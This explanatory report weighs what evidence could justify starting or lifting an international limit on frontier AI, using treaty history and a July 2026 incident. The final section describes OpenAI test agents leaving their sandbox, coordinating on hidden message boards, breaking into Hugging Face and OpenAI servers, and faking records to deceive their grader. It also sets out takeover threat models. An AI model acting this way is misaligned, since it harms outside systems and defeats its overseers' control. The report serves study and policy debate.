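| White House | Reciprocity, sound body | A deal with China that needs no global regulator (inferred) | Accept some rules | For a hotline only |
| Beijing | Reciprocity | An American offer to cap American companies (inferred) | Accept some rules | No |

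### Whether the conditions would work

Several of these conditions are hard to observe. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. If that share fell to 15%, signatories of the superintelligence statement would disagree about whether this was a broad consensus on safety, because the statement gives no figure. OpenAI's perplexity measure is easier to observe, and the company has begun publishing its own progress on it. However, the score depends on which text the testers use, so laboratories would have to agree on a test before comparing results.

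Other evidence would come too late. Ten years is a fair period for testing whether self-improvement takes off, but Christiano thinks there is a real risk of takeover within six to twelve months. Fast and deep adoption, the observation most likely to convince Narayanan and Kapoor, would also come after companies had trained the systems in question. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, rules on training are no longer enough. Governments would have to control who runs it, which takes more invasive monitoring. Waiting for this kind of proof may therefore lead to a stricter regime than the one sceptics rejected.

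It also matters whether somebody could bring a condition about on purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy the wording of a safety condition, whatever its intent. Someone who wanted to keep a limit could instead cause AI incidents. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a similar worry about Amodei's proposals. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so a regulator who approved models one at a time might approve dangerous work.

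This is less of a problem for conditions about reciprocity. If China opened its data centres to inspectors purely to win over American sceptics, the inspectors would still have access. Continued access would be much harder for a Chinese government to fake than a plan to stop.

Supporters say what would persuade them to end a ban, and sceptics can be read as saying what would persuade them to begin one. There is also a gap between these conditions. Someone who thinks that alignment is half solved and that China might cooperate has too little evidence to satisfy either side. Much of the practical argument is about what to do in that position, and Amodei, OpenAI and Christiano offer one answer, which is to go more slowly while the evidence comes in.

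### Writing the conditions into a treaty

Finke examines how governments could write such conditions into an agreement. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed an agreement capping training compute. A relaxation condition is an event that raises the cap, and a termination condition is one that ends the agreement permanently. He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early. START, the 1991 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years and allowed a country to withdraw at six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

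Finke thinks a good relaxation condition should accurately track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave states enough freedom, and have a successful precedent. He ranks accuracy highest, but it often conflicts with ease of verification. Everyone can agree when a fixed expiry date has arrived, but the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Finke therefore rates it low on accuracy, medium on freedom, and high on verifiability and precedent. He gives progress in safety research and in society's preparedness his highest grade for accuracy but only a medium one for verifiability.

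He illustrates the difficulty with an experiment in which researchers paid testers to look for inputs that would make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours in total, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that raised its cap after the first result would have relied on a test that was too easy.

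AI incidents are easier to count, but Finke considers their absence weak evidence. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If incidents fell to zero under a cap, that would show that people were handling capped systems well, but it would provide little evidence about the systems the cap had prevented.

Finke recommends postponing the relaxation conditions because nobody can yet write good ones. The cap would apply at once and last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption, which would need the parties' agreement. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions, they could agree to extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could leave at four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. He chose four months because that is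 roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so signatories could respond if an outsider started one. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

Finke's plan is weakest when the parties disagree. A government that had lost interest in the limit could refuse every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to expire. MIRI's newer draft is biased towards keeping the restrictions. It still has no end date, and an executive council, initially the United States and China, governs by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). If lifting the restrictions also needed unanimity, either country could keep them in place forever. Finke's version should therefore appeal to people who fear a permanent global authority, while MIRI's should appeal to those who fear superintelligence. A compromise might let the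 cap rise by a small fixed amount when the parties fail to agree, so that neither could get everything it wanted by refusing.

Finke also suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China on which risks matter and which methods might address them. He expects contradictory answers at present, but the survey would still be a cheap way to learn whether the two countries' experts could ever agree that a condition had been met.

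### Changes of mind so far

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and said more aggressive rules might be necessary if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he had decided that companies must slow down.

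Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names two things that convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Readers can check whether this has happened by about September 2027, although he says only that it could.

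He also says he opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to change his mind, and it doesn't depend on the Hugging Face attack. It also suggests that some people who opposed a pause in 2023 objected more to the timing than to the idea of a pause.

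Anthropic retreated in February because of competition, and none of this evidence concerns competition. The company had as many rivals in September as before. Amodei became more worried about the danger without becoming more optimistic about reciprocity, so he asks governments to require all the frontier companies to slow down while keeping export controls on China. February's change is also compatible with November's promise to stop, because a company can carry on with inadequate safeguards for years while believing that adequate ones are possible.

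Anthropic has since moved a short way toward the position in Amodei's essays. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though Diario TI reports that Amodei presents such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, but Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

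Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches, 2026) points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. But Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the prospectus is better evidence than the essay that the delay is real. The delay shows that Anthropic will give up some time for safety, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would stop.

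MIRI changed course for political reasons. In 2023 it made an international halt one of its main objectives, after policymakers had begun to discuss extinction risk much more. It wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that governments now seemed more likely to pass meaningful rules, an explanation that did not depend on new evidence about the danger.

Charlie Bullock, policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote in a post that Common Dreams reproduces that he would start to see Anthropic as a basically good actor again if it put significant resources behind strong federal bills based on Amodei's principles. He thinks the company wants to race towards self-improving AI with as little oversight as possible, and notes that the one federal bill it has supported did not do what Amodei's essay describes. He predicts that Anthropic won't back such bills, and suggests that somebody write one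 and ask the company to say publicly whether it supports it.

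## How new evidence has moved states in past treaties

A company can change its position as soon as its chief executive does, but a state usually has to persuade its legislature, armed forces, industries and the other parties to a treaty. Evidence that convinces a state's scientists may therefore not change its position for years. The cases below concern the ozone layer, nuclear testing, nuclear inspections and genetic research. The genetic research case never involved a treaty, but it is a well-documented example of reassuring evidence loosening strict rules.

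### The ozone layer

In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that industrial chemicals would eventually destroy 5 to 9% of the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. In March 1985, 28 countries concluded the Vienna Convention. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, they agreed to share information and allowed the UN's environment programme to start negotiating limits. Two months later, three British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone above Antarctica each spring.

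Industry moved before governments reached a deal. According to a chronology from NJIT, a university in New Jersey, CFC manufacturers said in June 1986 that safe substitutes might be possible for a high enough price. By September the largest producer, DuPont, was ready to call for worldwide limits on production. The United States proposed a 95% cut that December, then lowered its proposal to 50% in April 1987. On 16 September, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut from 1986 levels. The negotiators acted on a frightening observation and a plausible theory, since scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole only after the signing.

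Stronger evidence came in March 1988, when a NASA-sponsored panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere too. Earlier that month, DuPont had refused to stop making CFCs. Three weeks after refusing, it said it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In June 1990, the parties agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000.

The availability of substitutes, as well as science, may explain why states agreed to restrict CFCs. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes the common account that agreement was easy because substitutes already existed. She compares CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. In a 2021 version of the paper, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% after the agreement, and scientific articles by 500%, relative to the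 comparison group. This is good evidence that the treaty caused most of the development work. It is weaker evidence that companies had no idea beforehand what might replace CFCs, because a firm with a promising but expensive molecule had little reason to patent it while CFCs were legal and cheap.

Most plausibly, the discovery of the ozone hole helped to produce a moderate limit on CFCs, the limit made substitutes worth developing, and the substitutes made a complete phase-out affordable by the time the evidence showed it was needed. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Montreal Protocol would have come five to ten years later if the British team had not found the hole when it did. Nobody can check this estimate, but it is believable that the discovery brought the protocol forward.

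The same evidence did much less to persuade poorer countries. In March 1989 they opposed a faster timetable, citing the cost of substitutes and scientific uncertainty. The London meeting also set up a fund to help them pay, and China and India joined the protocol only afterwards.

### Nuclear test bans

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test killed a Japanese fisherman, and by 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. That summer their experts met in Geneva to assess whether a ban could be policed. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes what followed.

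The experts thought explosions in the air or the sea would be fairly easy to detect. A deep underground explosion releases no debris, so distant observers have to detect its seismic waves and distinguish them from an earthquake's. The experts had data from only one such explosion, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT). Based on this, they recommended a network of 160 to 170 land posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

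American underground tests that October suggested that explosions would be harder to detect than expected. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The data implied that the proposed network would reach its 90% target only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that could not be distinguished from a 5-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity would weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300, an effect called decoupling. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Soviet scientists eventually accepted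 the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

Romney's estimate turned out to be badly wrong. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the number of such earthquakes in the two countries was approximately zero. Part of the error lay in converting the magnitude of a seismic signal, *m*, into the yield of a bomb in kilotons, *Y*. Romney apparently used this formula:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

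In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which by this formula means about 19 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, seismologists later found a different relationship:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

There, the same magnitude corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons, so the American proposal would have restricted Soviet testing at that site more than seven times as tightly as its drafters believed.

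Someone who followed the best data in 1959 would have become less confident that a test ban was verifiable, and so moved away from the truth. Only two of the eight underground explosions in the October series had produced enough seismic data to evaluate the network, so she could have limited her error by using a wide range of likelihood ratios.

By 1962, better earthquake records had lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The United States reduced its demand for inspections on Soviet territory from 20 a year to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy, and more accurate earthquake counts did not address that fear.

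By then, fallout had also risen sharply after a huge series of tests, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and American strategy relied less on very large warheads. In the summer of 1963 the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each could monitor the others' tests from outside their territory. The US Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. The American military chiefs had made an extensive programme of underground tests a condition of their support. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

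Seismologists soon found a way to tell earthquakes from explosions. When the two produce equally large waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake produces much stronger surface waves. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor a comprehensive test ban as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963. Richards, a seismologist, may be generous to his own field in this assessment, but he could check the early claims against hundreds of later explosions. Negotiators did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996.

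The Soviet position on access changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let American seismologists install instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1987 the seismologists recorded chemical explosions that Soviet engineers set off for them to measure. In August and September 1988 the American and Soviet governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country's scientists measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Soviet government also signaled its intentions by taking the risk of opening such a secret place to a rival.

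The 1988 experiment concerned a narrower 1974 treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had delayed ratifying it, largely because of doubts about verification. In 1990 the two governments signed new measurement procedures, and the Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote. The Cold War was ending, so it is hard to say how much the experiment contributed. But it gave both sides data that neither could accuse the other of inventing. That is one reason Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are interested in mutually trusted research on checking AI agreements.

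In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, when approval required two-thirds. Opponents doubted that monitors would catch small or muffled tests, and many also doubted that the United States could keep its own warheads reliable without testing them. The vote followed party lines closely. In 2002 a committee of the US National Academies judged that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests, and that nobody could confidently hide an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. A second report in 2012 found that monitoring had improved. Neither report led to another vote. A senator could accept every technical finding and still think an undetected one-kiloton test was intolerable, because how much cheating to tolerate is a political question.

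### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Washington Institute notes that before 1991 Iraq appeared to comply fully with its inspection agreement. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret nuclear work, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, says there was no hard information.

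Iraq then lost the Gulf War, and the UN Security Council required it to admit inspectors on much tougher terms. Between May and September 1991, they found that Iraq had secretly enriched uranium and seized documents describing a weapons programme. Earlier inspectors had missed it because their main job was to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Iraq could have passed those checks almost as easily while cheating elsewhere as while complying. Years of clean reports were therefore weak evidence of compliance, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, though many people had treated them as strong evidence.

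Two more cases followed in 1993. South Africa disclosed that it had built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and secretly dismantled them, according to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty and refused a special inspection of discrepancies in its declaration. These repeated failures made it clear that the problem was in the inspection method. On 15 May 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, under which states supply more information and give inspectors wider access.

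Adopting the Additional Protocol took six years, even though almost every government already wanted the treaty to work. States with nuclear weapons gained better checks on everyone else and gave up little. Honest states without nuclear weapons lost some privacy and staff time. The protocol is also voluntary, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*, so a government with something to hide can decline it.

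Sceptics about AI treaties can fairly cite Iraq as proof that a state can cheat for years under inspection, though supporters can reply that the parties repaired the system once they knew. But the world found out because Iraq had lost a war, and an AI regime would need another way to discover what its inspectors were missing. The most obvious way to repeat the mistake made in Iraq would be to inspect only the data centres that governments declare.

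### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of American biologists called for a worldwide pause on certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. They worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with strict rules on containment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued a version of these rules as national guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound researchers mainly because the NIH, which pays for much of the country's biomedical research, could withdraw their funding. Other countries wrote their own guidelines.

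Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the rules clearly needed revision. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who thought the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. In June 1977, a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed old and new evidence about such bacteria, but looser rules did not take effect until January 1979.

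Much of the delay came from procedure and politics rather than biology. The NIH had said it would revise the guidelines frequently but had set out no procedure for doing so. Critics demanded hearings and environmental reviews, and one lawsuit sought to block a study designed to measure the risk. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills, none of which became law. The 1979 version of the guidelines allowed for continuous revision and eventual abolition.

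In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the caution set research back two or three years at most. He adds that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, without a treaty to coordinate them. Fredrickson and Walters both helped run the system they praise. Susan Wright's history, *Molecular Politics*, discusses the Falmouth workshop in a chapter on the politics of risk assessment and puts the phrase "new evidence" in quotation marks.

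The rules also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended Asilomar, asking how anyone could determine the real hazards without experimenting and taking some minimum of risk. A cap on AI training would raise the same problem. The biologists could at least test weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a superintelligence.

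### What moved states and what did not

The table separates the two test bans, because they went so differently.

| Case | Main doubt | Did the evidence settle it? | Was compliance cheap? | Time from evidence to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Whether the danger was real | Mostly, by 1988 | Increasingly, with aid for poorer states | Two years to a 50% cut, five to a phase-out |
| Partial test ban | Whether rivals could cheat | Yes, outside the underground environment | Yes, because underground tests continued | Nine years from the 1954 fallout |
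| Comprehensive test ban | Whether rivals could cheat, and whether warheads would stay reliable | Largely, but too late | No | Almost 30 years to a text, which the US Senate rejected |
| Stronger nuclear inspections | Whether existing inspections caught cheats | Yes, they did not | Yes, for honest states | Six years |
| Recombinant DNA (not a treaty) | Whether altered bacteria could spread disease | Mostly | Yes, because the rules became looser | About a year and a half from the workshop |

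Evidence had the most effect when it answered an objection the reluctant party actually held. American seismologists spent years studying whether they could detect Soviet tests, while the Soviet government was worried about spies. By the time the National Academies reported in 2002, many American opponents were at least as concerned about their own arsenal as about detecting tests. A successful trial of AI verification could have a similarly limited effect, because it would answer part of McBride and Thierer's case but do little to answer Trump's objection to global regulation as such.

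How much states had to give up seems to have mattered at least as much as proof. In 1963 the superpowers gave up the nuclear tests they could most easily do without and kept the rest. States tightened the ozone agreement as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals improved. A limit on frontier AI would require a large sacrifice today, since the leading companies and both leading governments want the systems it would prohibit. They would give up less if smaller or better-understood systems provided most of the benefits.

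Dugoua's finding only partly supports the idea that a modest AI limit would lead companies to develop substitutes. A company under a compute cap would have a reason to invest in safer systems if safety earned it permission to exceed the cap. But it would have an even more obvious reason to look for more efficient algorithms, which would undermine the limit. The parties to the ozone treaty, by contrast, wanted every new way of doing without CFCs.

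None of the treaties changed quickly by the standards of AI. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole, even though an existing convention allowed negotiations to begin. If Amodei is even roughly right that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, evidence of danger would not help unless governments already had a forum, a draft agreement and some idea of what would trigger a decision. This is a reason to start with modest agreements, as Villalobos and Maas propose, even for people who doubt that a ceiling is justified yet.

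These examples are a few famous cases, remembered because states acted. Evidence about climate change also grew stronger for decades, but the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets. The Paris Agreement has more than 190 parties but doesn't legally oblige them to achieve the reductions they announce, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains. The ozone hole, by contrast, presented a clear danger with clear solutions, as Jonathan Shanklin, one of its discoverers, points out in Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action—and Why Climate Change Hasn't*.

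People also tend to choose examples that fit their opinion. Someone who wants a treaty on AI will think of ozone, while someone who expects the danger to fade will think of recombinant DNA. To find out how often evidence moves states, a researcher would have to examine every dispute in which strong evidence appeared, including those where nothing followed. The cases where states acted can't show this on their own, because the history of four such cases would be the same even if states had done nothing in thirty-six others.

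## Reading an AI incident and the response to it

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 helped change Dario Amodei's mind, and both supporters and sceptics have since cited it. It is a useful case because there are two detailed accounts of it, one from the company responsible and one from outsiders. Readers who accept both accounts still disagree about what the attack means.

### What happened in July 2026

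Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports what they found in six days inside OpenAI. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems.

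OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public models have, to see what the models could do without them.

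Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that the intended flaw is useless in 30 to 40% of them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that got stuck found they could leave messages on a server that they all used to download software. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

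In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' reasoning and concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program marking the test worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained it, so they started several large projects to deceive it. OpenAI's summary puts more weight on the search for solutions, but both accounts describe the effort as pointless. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have handed in the ones they already had.

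The agents knew that they were exceeding their task. One paused after reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might help the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. The fakes that investigators found were small trials, meant to fool the marking program rather than people.

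The known damage was small for such a large intrusion. Schneier notes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. However, the agents had gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. By 19 July, when an OpenAI security alert finally led staff to investigate, the agents also controlled a group of OpenAI's servers.

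OpenAI could have caught this earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed such messages later that month. The people who handled a server failure in early July did not know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

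A good deal remains unknown. OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, which stopped at 13 July and so left out the break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators and the company agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. They had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found no case of it lying to them but can't rule it out.

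OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report. METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The large findings, such as the number of agents and the existence of the message board, are probably more reliable than any single anecdote about what an agent was thinking.

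### Three ways to read it

Paul Christiano treats the attack as an early form of loss of control. According to the introduction to his lectures, he thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in a personal essay that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). She fears that agents will set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, then recruit later and more capable models into it. She expects them to be capable of the first step within about six months, by around the end of February 2027.

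That percentage expresses how alarmed she is, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. The two missing steps might follow easily from what the agents already did, or they might be the hardest part. Still, this reading, unlike the others, predicts that investigators will start to find agents deceiving the staff who supervise them, including at companies that isolate their systems well.

Others think OpenAI ran a bad test. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, says the failure "isn't that the AI wanted to hack something". People had rewarded the models for reaching an objective, relaxed the normal controls and underestimated what the models would try. Jason Keirstead, a technology executive quoted by The Stack, says one of the agents' outside connections was entirely unnecessary. A heading in OpenAI's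 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. On this view, the problem should largely disappear once companies cut unnecessary outside connections, remove the impossible tasks and keep monitoring on.

Some evidence already counts against this theory. OpenAI rebuilt the server and tightened access to it, but agents had a new message board running by 8 July. That was only a partial test, because the agents still shared a server. OpenAI also found that, while it was training a model that contributed to the one behind the attack, the training rewarded complex cheating and the cheating became more common. One agent whose job was to recreate a software package broke into its testing system and copied the original. Agents from other companies have improvised message boards too, including in a British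 government test. The bad design of one sandbox can't explain all of this, though it can explain why the agents got as far as Hugging Face.

A third group sees the incident as a security failure that ordinary law can handle. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the attack with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI's staff never meant their agents to leave the sandbox. This difference matters because the Act requires intent, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) leaves open whether a company is liable under the Act when the hacker is an autonomous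 agent.

A civil claim for negligence looks more promising. The victim would have to show that the laboratory failed to take precautions against a foreseeable harm. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, says developers had long expected an incident like this. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to one. Both accounts would help a plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable, and each publicised attack makes it harder for a laboratory to claim that the next one was not. If ordinary law is enough, a few expensive judgments should make companies noticeably more careful.

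This argument is strongest inside one country. Schneier thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. An American court would have little power over a laboratory in Shanghai, which is one reason the United States and China promised each other an incident hotline. Even within one country, courts can't punish negligence that nobody reports, and the public learned of this attack because the victim noticed it and spoke first. Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the incident shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

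The table shows which observations would help to separate these readings, and which of the six claims behind a verified limit each reading concerns.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it | Claims concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control | Agents deceive their supervisors, even in well-isolated systems | Much more capable agents stay within their tasks for years | Danger, detection |
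| Badly isolated test | Better isolation and solvable tasks end the problem | Similar attacks during ordinary work, with safeguards on | Danger, sound body |
| Security failure for ordinary law | Lawsuits or prosecutions make companies careful | Attacks continue after judgments, or cross borders | Danger, need for an international body |

All three mainly concern the danger. The badly isolated test also supports competent testing standards, which somebody would have to write and enforce. The attack also bears on detection, because OpenAI took 11 days to notice what the agents were doing on its own machines after they rebuilt their message board. A company in that position could make an honest declaration to an international inspector and still be wrong. The attack provides almost no evidence about whether China would reciprocate, or how much the world would lose by slowing down.

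Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the attack was an early loss of control and a 60% chance that it was only a bad test. She might think there is a 40% chance that someone will find agents deceiving their supervisors at a well-run company during 2027 if the first view is right, and a 5% chance if the second is. Such a finding would raise her probability of an early loss of control from 40% to about 84%. A year without one would lower it to about 30%, provided that she would have heard of any case. If companies can keep such findings private, a year without one should lower it less.

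### Why both sides felt confirmed

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students with strong opinions on the death penalty two studies of it, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Both supporters and opponents found the study that agreed with them more convincing, saw more faults in the other one, and said afterwards they held their original view more strongly. The psychologists called this biased assimilation.

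Someone guilty of biased assimilation adjusts the standard of proof after seeing the result, whereas Anna and Ben, described earlier, had different expectations but applied them consistently. A sceptic might, for example, dismiss the finding about 700 attackers because an unreliable AI did most of the analysis, then accept the same report's statement that no agent seems to have erased its records. A supporter might do the reverse. A simple check is to ask whether the report's methods would have seemed good enough if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

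The economist Tyler Cowen tried to avoid this by listing reasons to be more worried and reasons to be less worried. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), he says the attack came sooner and was more dramatic than he expected, which should make people more worried. But he says they should be reassured that a Chinese model seemed to have performed well in Hugging Face's defence and that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. He complains that few commentators mention these reassuring facts.

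Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* disputes both reasons for reassurance. After the attack had succeeded, Hugging Face used the Chinese model to work out what had happened, so the model did not defend against the attack. It also argues that the lack of harm is poor evidence that future incidents will be mild, just as the first light rain at the edge of a hurricane is poor evidence of a mild hurricane.

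The objection about the Chinese model is factually correct, so that update isn't justified. Cowen is right that the lack of harm is some evidence against catastrophe, though his critic is right that the evidence is weak. If a harmless first attack has an 80% chance in a world where AI is heading for catastrophe and a 95% chance in a world where it isn't, someone who starts with a 30% probability of catastrophe should fall to about 27%.

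How surprised people were depended on what they already knew. Toner had expected such an attack, so the headline should have barely changed her view. Cotra had also expected misbehaviour, but she lists five things she had wrong before the investigation: the number of agents, the amount of secret messaging, their real goal, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other and their efforts to alter records. For a specialist, most of the evidence was in those details. They came out more than a month after the headlines, when people who had made up their minds in July had less reason to read them.

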